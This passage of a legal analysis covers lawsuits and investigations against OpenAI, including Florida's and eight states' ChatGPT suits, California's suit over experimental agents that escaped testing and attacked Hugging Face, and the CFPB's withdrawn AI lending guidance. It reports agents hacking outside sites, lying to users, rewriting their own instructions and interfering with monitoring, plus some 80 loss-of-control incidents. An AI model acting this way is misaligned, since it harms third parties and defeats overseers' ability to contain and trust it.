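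Florida's experience with Meta probably explains why Uthmeier pleaded only state law against OpenAI, which kept the case in Highlands County. The state had sued Meta over Instagram and Facebook with a federal COPPA claim. In November 2024 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was handling the consolidated social media cases in California, ruled that a Florida court could not hear that claim, because COPPA suits generally have to be filed where the defendant is located. Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf* reports that she told the state to refile in a suitable district, such as Meta's.

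### The request to limit new models and bar minors

On September 28, 2026, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continued. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, the state mainly sought to bar OpenAI from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state also wanted the company to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, collecting young children's data without parental consent, and using human-like language and other features that prolong conversations.

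Much of the evidence concerned OpenAI's agents, which act on computers by themselves, rather than conversations with consumers. The state cited the agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites and unauthorized access to an Australian health site. Uthmeier also cited the industry's own warnings. Because Altman had publicly supported slowing down, the state wrote that the defendants had "asked the government to tie them to the mast."

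OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). That is a fair reply to the mast argument, because a company can support a rule that binds its competitors too and still object to being the only one bound.

The requests about advertising and children's data fit a consumer-protection act well, since they concern what OpenAI tells Floridians and what data it collects from them. The requested limit on model development does not fit well, because OpenAI is based in San Francisco and a model under development has no consumers yet. A county-level judge would have to decide what counts as a guardrail and who is independent enough to supply one, and the order would affect users everywhere. OpenAI had recently paused training of its most capable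 models until it had better safeguards. The pause suggests the company could accept some restriction, but it weakens the case for an urgent order.

A ban on minors using ChatGPT would face a constitutional objection. In August 2025 a federal judge, Mark Walker, refused Uthmeier's request for a temporary injunction against Snapchat under a Florida law that keeps children off certain social media. Walker found the law probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025). Florida appealed, arguing that the case belonged in state court (Minsky, 2025, *Fla. Urges 11th Circ. To Remand Snap Inc. Suit To State Court*). Its case against OpenAI was in state court, but the First Amendment applies there too. The state also had no statute ordering companies to keep minors off chatbots, so it had to rely on a general ban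 on unfair practices. A request for age checks and parental consent would have been narrower and easier to defend.

### Eight suits in one day

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Like Florida, they allege that OpenAI knew or could have foreseen that ChatGPT would hurt people, told the public that it had tested the chatbot properly, and cut back on safety to make money. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) lists the alleged harms, including dangerous medical advice, encouragement of paranoia, and coaching in suicide and violence. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT prompts teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents.

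The states also accused OpenAI of creating rogue agents that hacked other companies, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions. Idaho warned of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse." Some of the states want limits on models that improve themselves. That request has the same weakness as Florida's attempt to restrict model development, because consumer-protection acts protect people who buy or use products. A state could argue more modestly that OpenAI sold its agents as safe while knowing they might escape control. The remedy would be honest advertising or a restriction on selling agents in the state, not control over research. California has sued separately over the Hugging Face attack.

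The eight states coordinated but filed separately, each in its own courts, probably because each attorney general enforces a different act, with its own tests and penalties, and because state courts offer a home advantage. OpenAI would have trouble moving the cases to federal court. Companies often move state-law cases there on the ground that the two sides are citizens of different states, but a state is not a "citizen" under that rule. OpenAI's other main route to federal court also looked unpromising after the September ruling in Florida's case.

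Separate cases burden OpenAI more than the states. The states must each pay for experts and may get conflicting rulings, but OpenAI has to defend the same records before eight judges and cannot end the litigation by winning once. A damaging document that comes out in one court can also strengthen the other seven cases.

Eight of the nine attorneys general now suing over ChatGPT's effects on users are Republicans, and the ninth, Arizona's, is a Democrat. That makes it hard to portray the suits as partisan resistance to the Trump administration, even though the administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI.

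### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. According to the company's response in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), the service is for people aged 13 and over, and users under 18 need a parent's permission. OpenAI says nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. The company also says it reminds users to take breaks and consults outside experts.

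These figures are plausible, but they are weak evidence about the teenagers in the lawsuits. The average could be under 15 minutes even if a small group spent hours a day in conversation, and someone who asks for help with algebra may also ask about suicide. OpenAI would need to publish figures for its heaviest and most distressed users to answer the states on this point.

The company's better argument is that its recent changes reduce the need for a new court order. In August 2026 it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections on suicide and sexual content, and the states' allegations may all concern earlier events. A judge might agree, though penalties for past violations would still be available. The argument weakened in October, when Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for children, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

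### Causation

OpenAI has already used its causation defense in private suits. After a student killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, victims and relatives sued the company. In the *Elizabeth Mall complaint*, a Florida woman seeks damages for her injuries, which she blames on reduced safety testing. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss one woman's suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

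Courts usually don't hold a defendant liable for someone else's crime unless the defendant could have foreseen it. Florida alleges that the gunman asked ChatGPT how many deaths would draw national attention, when the student union was busiest and how to use his handgun. A person who read those messages together would have been alarmed, but software processed them, so a court would have to decide whether OpenAI "knew" something that no employee had read. Ferguson's "reason to know" test in the Rytr case raises much the same question. Florida prosecutors also have an open criminal investigation into the chat logs, according to the state's Attorney General.

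The states can avoid most of this difficulty with their deception claims, which do not require proof that ChatGPT killed anyone. Florida's test requires that a statement mislead people "to the consumer's detriment," so OpenAI may argue that people who used the free version without incident lost nothing. Florida can respond that they gave up their personal data in exchange for using it.

The negligence, product and nuisance counts require much more. Most of the tragedies in the complaint happened outside Florida, and the only deaths it places there are those of the four victims in two murder cases. To show wider harm, the state relies on studies that often cannot separate cause from effect. In an MIT Media Lab experiment, for example, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, but lonely people may use it more.

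### Speech

OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment. A widow whose husband died in the Florida State shooting has told a federal court that the amendment cannot shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. At an early stage of *Garcia*, Judge Conway declined to call chatbot output speech. That ruling helps the widow's argument but is not binding precedent.

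The free speech defense threatens some of the states' claims far more than others. It does not protect misleading advertising about OpenAI's testing. OpenAI has a stronger position when a state objects to what ChatGPT said, because much of that information, such as how a handgun works, can lawfully be printed in a manual. Florida's attempt to stop ChatGPT from using first-person language is also vulnerable. The state would be dictating how a speaker addresses its audience, even though a notice could keep users from mistaking ChatGPT for a person.

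### Federal law

OpenAI failed to keep Florida's case in federal court, but that decided only where the case would be heard. The company can still argue in state court that federal law overrides the claims. COPPA bars states from imposing liability that is inconsistent with its rules, but Florida's fourth count would require the same notices and parental consent that COPPA does. OpenAI would have to show that the state is seeking something different, and Florida's request for an injunction barring all minors comes closer to that than its complaint does.

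Another possible defense is Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for information that others provide, such as users' posts. ChatGPT composes its own replies, so the protection fits them poorly, although the replies draw on the user's words and on text that others wrote. Section 230 would not cover OpenAI's own advertising.

Congress has passed no law that displaces state consumer-protection acts for AI companies. The failed proposals to pause state AI laws concerned a different issue, because these nine suits rely mainly on general statutes that apply equally to businesses outside AI.

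### The Meta settlement

The model for these lawsuits is the states' litigation against Meta over children's use of Facebook and Instagram. Florida and a coalition of other states sued Meta in 2023, and their federal cases joined a consolidated proceeding before Judge Gonzalez Rogers. She narrowed the claims but let most of them proceed. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Meta's Motion to Dismiss* (2024) addressed Florida's suit.

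In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state, according to Levy's Associated Press reports. Meta also had to add stronger safety measures for children. The settlement is more than 15,000 times the roughly $1.17 million that companies had to pay in the FTC's cases over exaggerated AI claims.

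The settlement shows attorneys general that a very rich technology company will pay to end such a case, and it shows OpenAI that delay may be expensive. It is less useful as a legal precedent because it does not establish that the states' theory was correct. The social media cases focused on features such as alerts and endless feeds, which work the same way whatever the posts contain. With ChatGPT, the states often object to the replies themselves, which makes the speech defense more important.

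Meta's safety measures did not bind its competitors, and Meta quickly urged them to adopt similar ones. OpenAI is asking for industry-wide rules before settling any of the lawsuits. Nine attorneys general cannot write those rules by suing one company, but they can make operating without rules expensive enough that OpenAI lobbies for them.

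## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over models the company had not released, whereas Florida and the eight states that followed it are suing over a product that people already use. In July, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

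Consumer law normally starts with a sale or an advertisement. Suppose a carmaker tests a prototype on a private track, and the car breaks through the fence and damages a neighbor's house. The neighbor can sue for negligence, but NHTSA has no cars to recall or owners to notify, and the FTC has no obvious case because the company has not misled anyone. That changes if the carmaker had told its customers that engineers watched every test and that no car could leave the track. The company would then have made a false claim to its customers, though not about the car they bought.

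California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sees little difference between testing a dangerous product and selling one. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies must not "build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards," whether the thing is a car or a toy. To apply that principle to OpenAI, his office relied on two older laws: public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, California's consumer-protection act, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

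### OpenAI's statements about its safeguards

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to prevent damage outside. According to the complaint, OpenAI removed or left out protections that it builds into released models, and broke its own internal policies. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources.

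As under Section 5, the state needs to show only that the statements would probably deceive people, not that OpenAI meant to deceive them or that anyone lost money. It is harder to connect the statements to something people buy, because someone who pays for ChatGPT to draft emails gets the same product however closely OpenAI monitors its unreleased models.

California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), when it let a suit go ahead over Nike's public statements about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. Better conditions would not have changed the shoes, but the court treated the statements as commercial speech because Nike was describing its own business to potential buyers. The justices split 4–3, and the parties later settled. The court's reasoning fits statements about AI testing fairly well, particularly when the customer is a business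 deciding whether to connect OpenAI's software to its own systems.

OpenAI can answer that it never hid the danger. California itself says the company has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Four days before the state sued, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the companies' own warnings to argue that a court must stop them. For example, it cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. People who have heard such warnings are hard to deceive about whether AI is dangerous.

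People who know about a danger can still be deceived about what a company is doing to contain it. A general warning does not correct a specific false statement, just as fine print does not correct a false headline. Much therefore depends on OpenAI's exact words. A court might dismiss a claim of "robust" monitoring as too vague to test. But according to the state, OpenAI also assured the public that it kept its experiments under constant oversight. If it did, its own account that it learned about the attack from the victim is strong evidence that the assurance was false.

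### Claims that do not depend on deceived consumers

California also objects to the testing itself. To show that the testing was an unfair practice or a public nuisance, the state does not have to prove that anyone believed a false statement by OpenAI.

California's courts have not settled what "unfair" means in consumer cases. Some have borrowed the federal test, which is based on the injury, whether consumers could have avoided it, and the benefits of the practice. Hugging Face's users could not have avoided an attack they knew nothing about. They were not OpenAI's customers, at least in this matter, but the FTC did not require a customer relationship in the Rytr case, where it relied on harm to people who read fake reviews.

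The benefits are harder to judge. OpenAI was testing its models for dangerous abilities, which most people would want it to do, and companies might test less if courts made every accident in testing expensive. But California is not asking OpenAI to stop testing for hacking skills. The relevant benefit is therefore what OpenAI gained by testing with weak containment, which is mostly saved time and money, so this part of the legal test probably favors the state.

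Injury is the weakest element. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The intrusion was real, but the measurable loss was small, so the state would probably have to argue that much larger injuries were likely.

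Public nuisance, which protects rights shared by the public, may suit the facts better. A typical nuisance is an activity on one's own property that affects other people's, such as a factory that fills a town with smoke. The state makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's experiments, arguing that governments, businesses and ordinary users should not have to pay to protect themselves from them.

OpenAI had not sold the models that attacked Hugging Face, which also helps California by weakening an objection that has defeated other nuisance suits. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not extend to making and selling a lawful product. California's courts have been more receptive to such suits. In 2017, a state appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for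 use in homes while knowing it was hazardous.

The lead paint, however, was in a very large number of homes. Bonta has warned that agents could hack the power grid and medical and financial institutions, but the known attacks do not appear to have shut down any such service. A judge asked to end a nuisance will also want to know whether it is continuing. California can point to similar incidents that came to light after July. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally could interfere with its monitoring. OpenAI says it has moved testing into more isolated environments, tightened internet access and added monitoring. If those measures work, the case for a court order will weaken over time.

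### What California could win

The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It also wants refunds of money that OpenAI improperly obtained, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation.

How a judge counts violations matters here as much as it does in Florida. If the judge treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted each misled customer as a violation, and the state proved there were a million in California, the maximum would be $5 billion. The deception claim could therefore cost OpenAI far more than the claim about the testing itself.

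Refunds would be difficult to calculate, because customers who paid for ChatGPT received it. Profits would also be difficult to calculate, because OpenAI had not sold the experimental models. The state would have to show that cutting corners in testing earned the company money in some other way, perhaps by getting later products to market sooner.

The deception claim has the drawback seen in DoNotPay's case, because OpenAI could comply with an order against misleading statements by saying less about its safeguards and continuing to test as before. The nuisance claim brings no penalties, but it could lead to an order about the testing. A San Francisco judge is better placed to issue one than the Florida judge whom Uthmeier asked to restrict model development, because OpenAI is based in San Francisco. The judge would still have to decide how much containment is enough, with little law to guide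 the decision.

### The 80 incidents and the missing records

OpenAI told Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, so at least 53 had not been made public.

The total is a poor measure of danger without the severity of each incident and the number of tests OpenAI ran. According to a CNBC report reposted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026), Bonta described the incidents as "involving loss of control and access to third-party networks and websites." That description could cover both the attack on Hugging Face and an agent opening a prohibited web page. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said most of the cases the company had identified were of low severity, with little or no impact.

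The state says OpenAI refused to provide a detailed list, which would show who is right. In response to subpoenas, the company allegedly sent some public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which summarizes reports by the BBC and the *Guardian*, quotes OpenAI as saying it has been transparent and responsive to Bonta's office. Both sides may be partly right, since the state got the figure of 80 from OpenAI.

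Bonta's office served a subpoena on September 30 and sued 47 days later, though it could have first asked a judge to enforce the subpoena. A lawsuit gives it broader access to OpenAI's records and testimony, and the judge can punish a party that withholds evidence. Until it gets that evidence, the state is asking for orders over incidents that it mostly cannot describe.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI's main public answer is that California is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The BBC noted that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also said their models staged similar attacks. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that OpenAI also says it has published a detailed technical report, paid for and published an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. The company also repeated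 its call for industry-wide safety standards.

Being singled out is rarely a defense to a lawsuit, but it would limit the remedy, because an order would bind only OpenAI. The nonprofits' suit against five companies would avoid that problem. However, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law, unlike the attorney general, must show that they lost money or property because of the practice.

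OpenAI has a stronger policy argument about disclosure. Bonta is using the company's own reports as evidence against it, so other developers may decide to publish less. The concern is reasonable but would be more persuasive if OpenAI had published all 80 incidents. California's alternative is a court order requiring the company to disclose, which does not depend on its goodwill.

No ruling in the case is known. As of November 17, OpenAI does not appear to have responded in court.

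### The FTC's investigation

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. It had opened the investigation that summer.

Most other details come from unnamed people. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, attributed the confirmation to an unnamed FTC official. They reported that the investigation began before the July attack and also covers METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) relied on a single unnamed source.

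Two days after the confirmation, Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the inquiry reportedly focused on safety controls for agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments. If the FTC opened the investigation before the attack on Hugging Face, the attack cannot have prompted it, though the agency may have widened the investigation afterward.

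METR's role is the least clear part. It is a nonprofit, so the FTC probably cannot charge it with deceptive business practices. But the FTC can send civil investigative demands to witnesses as well as suspects, and METR published an independent investigation of OpenAI's agents in August. The FTC more likely wants METR's records than intends to accuse it of anything. Companies may still give outside evaluators less access if they expect the evaluators' notes to end up with the government.

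Capelouto and Gold reported that the FTC expected to demand information from the companies in the weeks after September 30. The agency does not appear to have announced any such demands, which are normally confidential, or any charges. The *Guardian* still described the investigation as under way in mid-November. Two months without an announcement is weak evidence of neglect, because FTC cases can take years, as Workado's did.

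If the FTC did bring a case, it could make much the same deception and unfairness arguments as California. It could not sue for public nuisance, which is a state-law claim.

### Ferguson's tool and the problem of intent

Ferguson discussed AI agents at a Reuters event on September 25, five days before the FTC confirmed its investigation. He said that when "someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody asks what to do about the tool. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ferguson sees humanlike language about agents as a way for companies to avoid liability for results they caused. He does not want new laws yet, because he thinks regulators should first find out whether consumer-protection and product-liability law are enough.

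This is consistent with his dissent in the Rytr case, because any deception there depended on a customer's use of the company's software, while OpenAI's own agents acted without an intermediary.

Ferguson's comparison fits the Hugging Face attack imperfectly, because nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agents, which were supposed to be taking a test, to attack the platform. A closer comparison is a guard dog that gets out of the yard and bites a passerby. The owner chose the dog and built the fence, and may well be liable even without having ordered the bite. OpenAI may likewise be liable under Section 5, which does not require the FTC to prove that a company intended harm.

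Zweifel-Keegan went further than Ferguson's words justify. Ferguson had also said that "audit trails tell the real story," and Zweifel-Keegan concluded that companies now face a de facto federal standard requiring detailed logs of what they instruct and permit their agents to do. A conference remark creates no legal duty, though keeping such logs is sensible, since a company that cannot show what it told an agent will struggle to defend itself.

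Intent matters much more under computer-crime law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised this problem at a Senate hearing on rogue AI that autumn. He agreed with Ferguson that agents do not act independently of the companies that make them. But the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without permission. OpenAI's employees intended to run a test. The agents may have deliberately sought access to Hugging Face, but a program is not a person under the act, and a court probably could not treat the agents' purpose as the company's.

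A legal nonprofit is already testing a similar question under state law. It sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that the breach violated the state's computer-crime statute. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the group alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Proving that allegation would not by itself show that OpenAI knowingly broke into Hugging Face. The group would have to persuade the court that a company that ignores signs of misbehavior is responsible for whatever its agents do next.

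Ohm's point weakens Ferguson's case for waiting, because existing law may be enough for civil orders and still leave prosecutors with nothing to charge, however reckless a company was. It does not refute Ferguson's point, because liability under consumer law depends on whether a practice misleads or harms people, while liability under hacking law depends on what someone meant to do.

| Law | Must the public be misled? | Must the company have intended the act? | Main difficulty in this case |
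|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law or Section 5: deception | Yes | No | Connecting statements about testing to what customers buy |
| Unfair Competition Law or Section 5: unfairness | No | No | The measurable injury was small |
| Public nuisance | No | No, though its knowledge of the danger matters | Showing a continuing danger to many people |
| Computer-crime law | No | Yes, or at least known of it | Nobody at OpenAI appears to have ordered the attack |

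### The White House commitments

In the same week that the FTC confirmed its investigation, leading AI developers made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Zweifel-Keegan, of the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes them as promises to build best practices in governance and new layers of accountability into the way companies develop AI. An IAPP headline called the commitments "morally binding," but he argues that the FTC can also enforce them.

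The argument is that a voluntary promise becomes a factual claim once a company makes it in public. Suppose a developer signs the commitments, writes on its website, "Independent experts approve every dangerous test before we run it," and later runs one without asking them. The FTC could charge the developer with deception, but it could seek penalties only if the developer later broke the resulting order.

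The FTC has enforced voluntary promises this way for years. It charged companies that falsely claimed to follow Privacy Shield, a voluntary program for handling Europeans' personal data. It also accused Facebook of breaking privacy promises to its users, and Facebook accepted an order in 2012. After the agency alleged that Facebook had broken that order, the company agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion.

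The White House commitments are a weaker basis for a case, partly because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to follow "best practices" when it can argue about which practices are best. AI developers also made these commitments to the president, whereas Facebook made its promises to people deciding what to share on its service. The FTC would have to show that ordinary customers would probably hear of the commitments and care about them. That would be fairly easy if a company repeated them in its advertising, but much harder if it mentioned them only at the White House.

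Enforcement could also reward the wrong companies. A developer that did not sign at the White House made no promise it could break, and one that did sign can announce a policy change before making it. The more precisely a company describes its safeguards, the easier it is to sue, so lawyers may advise clients to promise very little.

The FTC may not act, because the president who brokered the commitments also largely controls the agency. State attorneys general do not answer to him, and they could treat the commitments as claims to consumers under their own consumer-protection acts. California's case over OpenAI's safeguards is already testing that theory. If a judge finds that statements about internal testing can deceive customers, breaking the White House commitments will become riskier. The commitments will be of little use in court if the judge instead finds that OpenAI's testing of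 unreleased models does not affect customers' decisions to buy ChatGPT.

When Bonta cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The caption of his complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but a state can ask a court to enforce a signed agreement without showing that the promise persuaded anyone to buy a subscription.

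## Algorithmic lending and the shrinking of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

California is using general consumer law against OpenAI because no statute covers the testing of unreleased models. In lending, a specific federal law has required companies since 1976 to tell people why they refused them credit, even when a machine-learning model made the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees lenders, had issued guidance on how companies that use AI should comply, but withdrew it in 2025 while its leaders were trying to lay off most of its staff.

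### The duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the act, generally requires lenders to tell applicants their decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A lender that denies an application must send an adverse-action notice that either gives the principal reasons or tells the applicant how to get them.

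Regulation B requires a lender's reasons for denying credit to be specific, so a lender cannot say only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on the rule suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and it does not require the lender to explain how each factor counted against them.

An applicant who knows why a lender denied them credit can correct a mistake in the lender's records or fix the problem before applying again. A written reason also makes discrimination harder to hide. Applicants can sue over a violation and win punitive damages of up to $10,000, but a person who receives a false reason usually has no way to know it. Enforcing the duty to give accurate reasons therefore depends heavily on an agency that can examine lenders.

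### Why a complex model makes this hard

Older credit scorecards give each answer a fixed number of points. If an applicant earned 10 of a possible 60 points for payment history, the lender can see that payment history lowered the score. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one fact about the applicant can depend on all the others.

Suppose a model estimates the typical approved applicant's risk of default at 3 percent, and the lender refuses anyone above 8 percent. An applicant has overdrawn her bank account three times in two months, started her job five months ago and asked for a large loan. The size of the loan adds 3 percentage points to her risk. The overdrafts alone would add 1 point, and so would the new job, but together they add 5 because people with both have defaulted much more often. Her estimated risk is 11 percent.

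The lender now has to decide how much the overdrafts mattered. Without them, the applicant's risk would fall by 4 points, which makes them a bigger reason than the size of the loan. If the lender instead splits the 5 points equally between the overdrafts and the job, each gets 2.5, and the size of the loan becomes the biggest reason. Both methods are defensible. Here the lender can list all three factors, but in a model with hundreds of inputs, the choice of method can determine which reasons the applicant is told.

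In January 2025, the CFPB published examiners' findings on credit-scoring models, some of which used more than a thousand inputs. The examiners told lenders to test and validate the methods used to choose the reasons given in adverse action notices. A lender that can't do this could use a simpler model, which might be less accurate.

### What the guidance required

The CFPB issued its first circular on the subject in 2022. The law firm Krieg DeVault summarized it as covering lenders that use complex algorithms, including AI, in any aspect of their credit decisions. The bureau said that a lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for its decisions, and that a lender's failure to understand its own technology is not a defense.

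In its second circular, in 2023, the CFPB warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on a checklist when the real reason for a refusal is something else. Many lenders use the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample form. If a model marked an applicant down for their occupation, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate explanation.

For the woman with the overdrafts, this invented notice would fail:

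> We cannot approve your application because it did not reach the minimum score set by our automated credit model.

A failing score is one of the explanations that Regulation B expressly rejects, and it gives her nothing to correct. This one would probably meet the duty:

> We cannot approve your application for a $12,000 loan. The main reasons are that you overdrew your checking account three times in the last 60 days, the loan is large compared with your income, and you have been in your current job for less than six months.

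She could now ask for a smaller loan, or tell the lender that the overdrafts were her bank's mistake. If the lender had instead ticked "limited credit experience" on the sample form, the notice would look just as proper as the accurate one. It would still break the law, because that was not the reason for the refusal, and she would probably never find out.

### The withdrawal

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew both AI circulars along with 65 other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau wrote that it would issue guidance only where necessary and where it would reduce compliance burdens. It said many past documents had gone beyond the statutes, but did not single out the two on AI. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and promised a further review. It does not appear to have reissued either circular since.

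The duty to give reasons still applies after the withdrawal because it comes from the statute and Regulation B, so a lender that sends the bad notice above is still breaking the law. The more important change was in enforcement. The bureau wrote that it was reducing enforcement to what the statutes require and that, during the review, it would not prioritize action against companies that departed from the withdrawn guidance.

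The bureau justified this by pointing to other enforcers, including the FTC, the Justice Department, the banking regulators and the states. The argument is partly right, because several agencies can pursue the same lender. But the FTC has no authority over banks, and the same notice withdrew a 2022 rule that had broadly interpreted the states' power to enforce federal consumer-finance law. States keep the power the statute gives them, but they no longer have the bureau's support if a lender disputes its extent.

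### Discriminatory effect

The bureau has gone further on discrimination by changing Regulation B itself. Since the 1970s, the regulation had recognized an "effects test," under which a lender could be liable for disparate impact, meaning the unequal effect of a neutral practice.

Suppose a student lender's model uses the default rate at each applicant's college and approves 60 percent of white applicants and 42 percent of Black applicants. Without that input, it would approve 59 and 51 percent, with almost no increase in losses. Under the effects test, the lender would have to show that the input served a legitimate business need. The lender could still lose if another model served that need about as well with less harm to Black applicants. Nobody would have to prove that the lender meant to discriminate, which matters for AI because a model can use stand-ins for race that no employee chose.

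On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a final rule removing the disparate impact test, which took effect on July 21. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a law firm's client note, reports that the bureau adopted its proposal unchanged after about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* ties the change to an April 2025 presidential order that told all agencies to stop using disparate impact.

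The CFPB argues that the 1974 act lacks the language about effects that courts relied on in employment and housing law. Its opponents cite the act's legislative history and five decades in which regulators, including CFPB leaders under three earlier administrations, read it the other way. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warned clients that courts may not accept the bureau's reading. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute.

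Even if a court strikes the rule down, however, lenders might face little liability, because the act protects a lender that followed an official CFPB rule in good faith. A lender that stopped testing its model for unequal results in July 2026 could raise that defense for its conduct while the rule stands. Home loans are a partial exception, because the Fair Housing Act also covers them and the Supreme Court recognized disparate impact claims under that law in 2015.

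### Staff, money and cases

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has published the best official account of what happened to the bureau. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) covers February to August 2025, when the bureau's leaders ordered staff to stop work, closed examinations of financial companies, ended contracts and enforcement cases, and terminated employees. The bureau disputed the report's accuracy, but GAO stood by it. GAO has left the effects of the changes to a later report.

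The closed examinations matter most for AI lending because examiners can ask to see a model without first suspecting a violation. That is how the bureau had learned that lenders were not validating the reasons they gave for adverse credit decisions. The bureau later said that examinations would resume, with staff reading a "humility pledge" before each one, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Workers in Limbo Following New White House Cutbacks*.

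In April 2025, the administration announced that it wanted to cut the bureau from 1,689 positions to 207, a reduction of 88 percent, according to AP's *Trump administration’s changes to the CFPB cost Americans $19 billion*. A revised plan from March 2026 would keep about 550. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) called that a cut of about two-thirds, but Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* described it as a cut of around half of the remaining workforce. Both can be right if about 1,100 people were left by then, which would mean that a third of the staff had gone without any mass layoff. The bureau could do less than even that number suggests, because its leaders had ordered many employees not to work.

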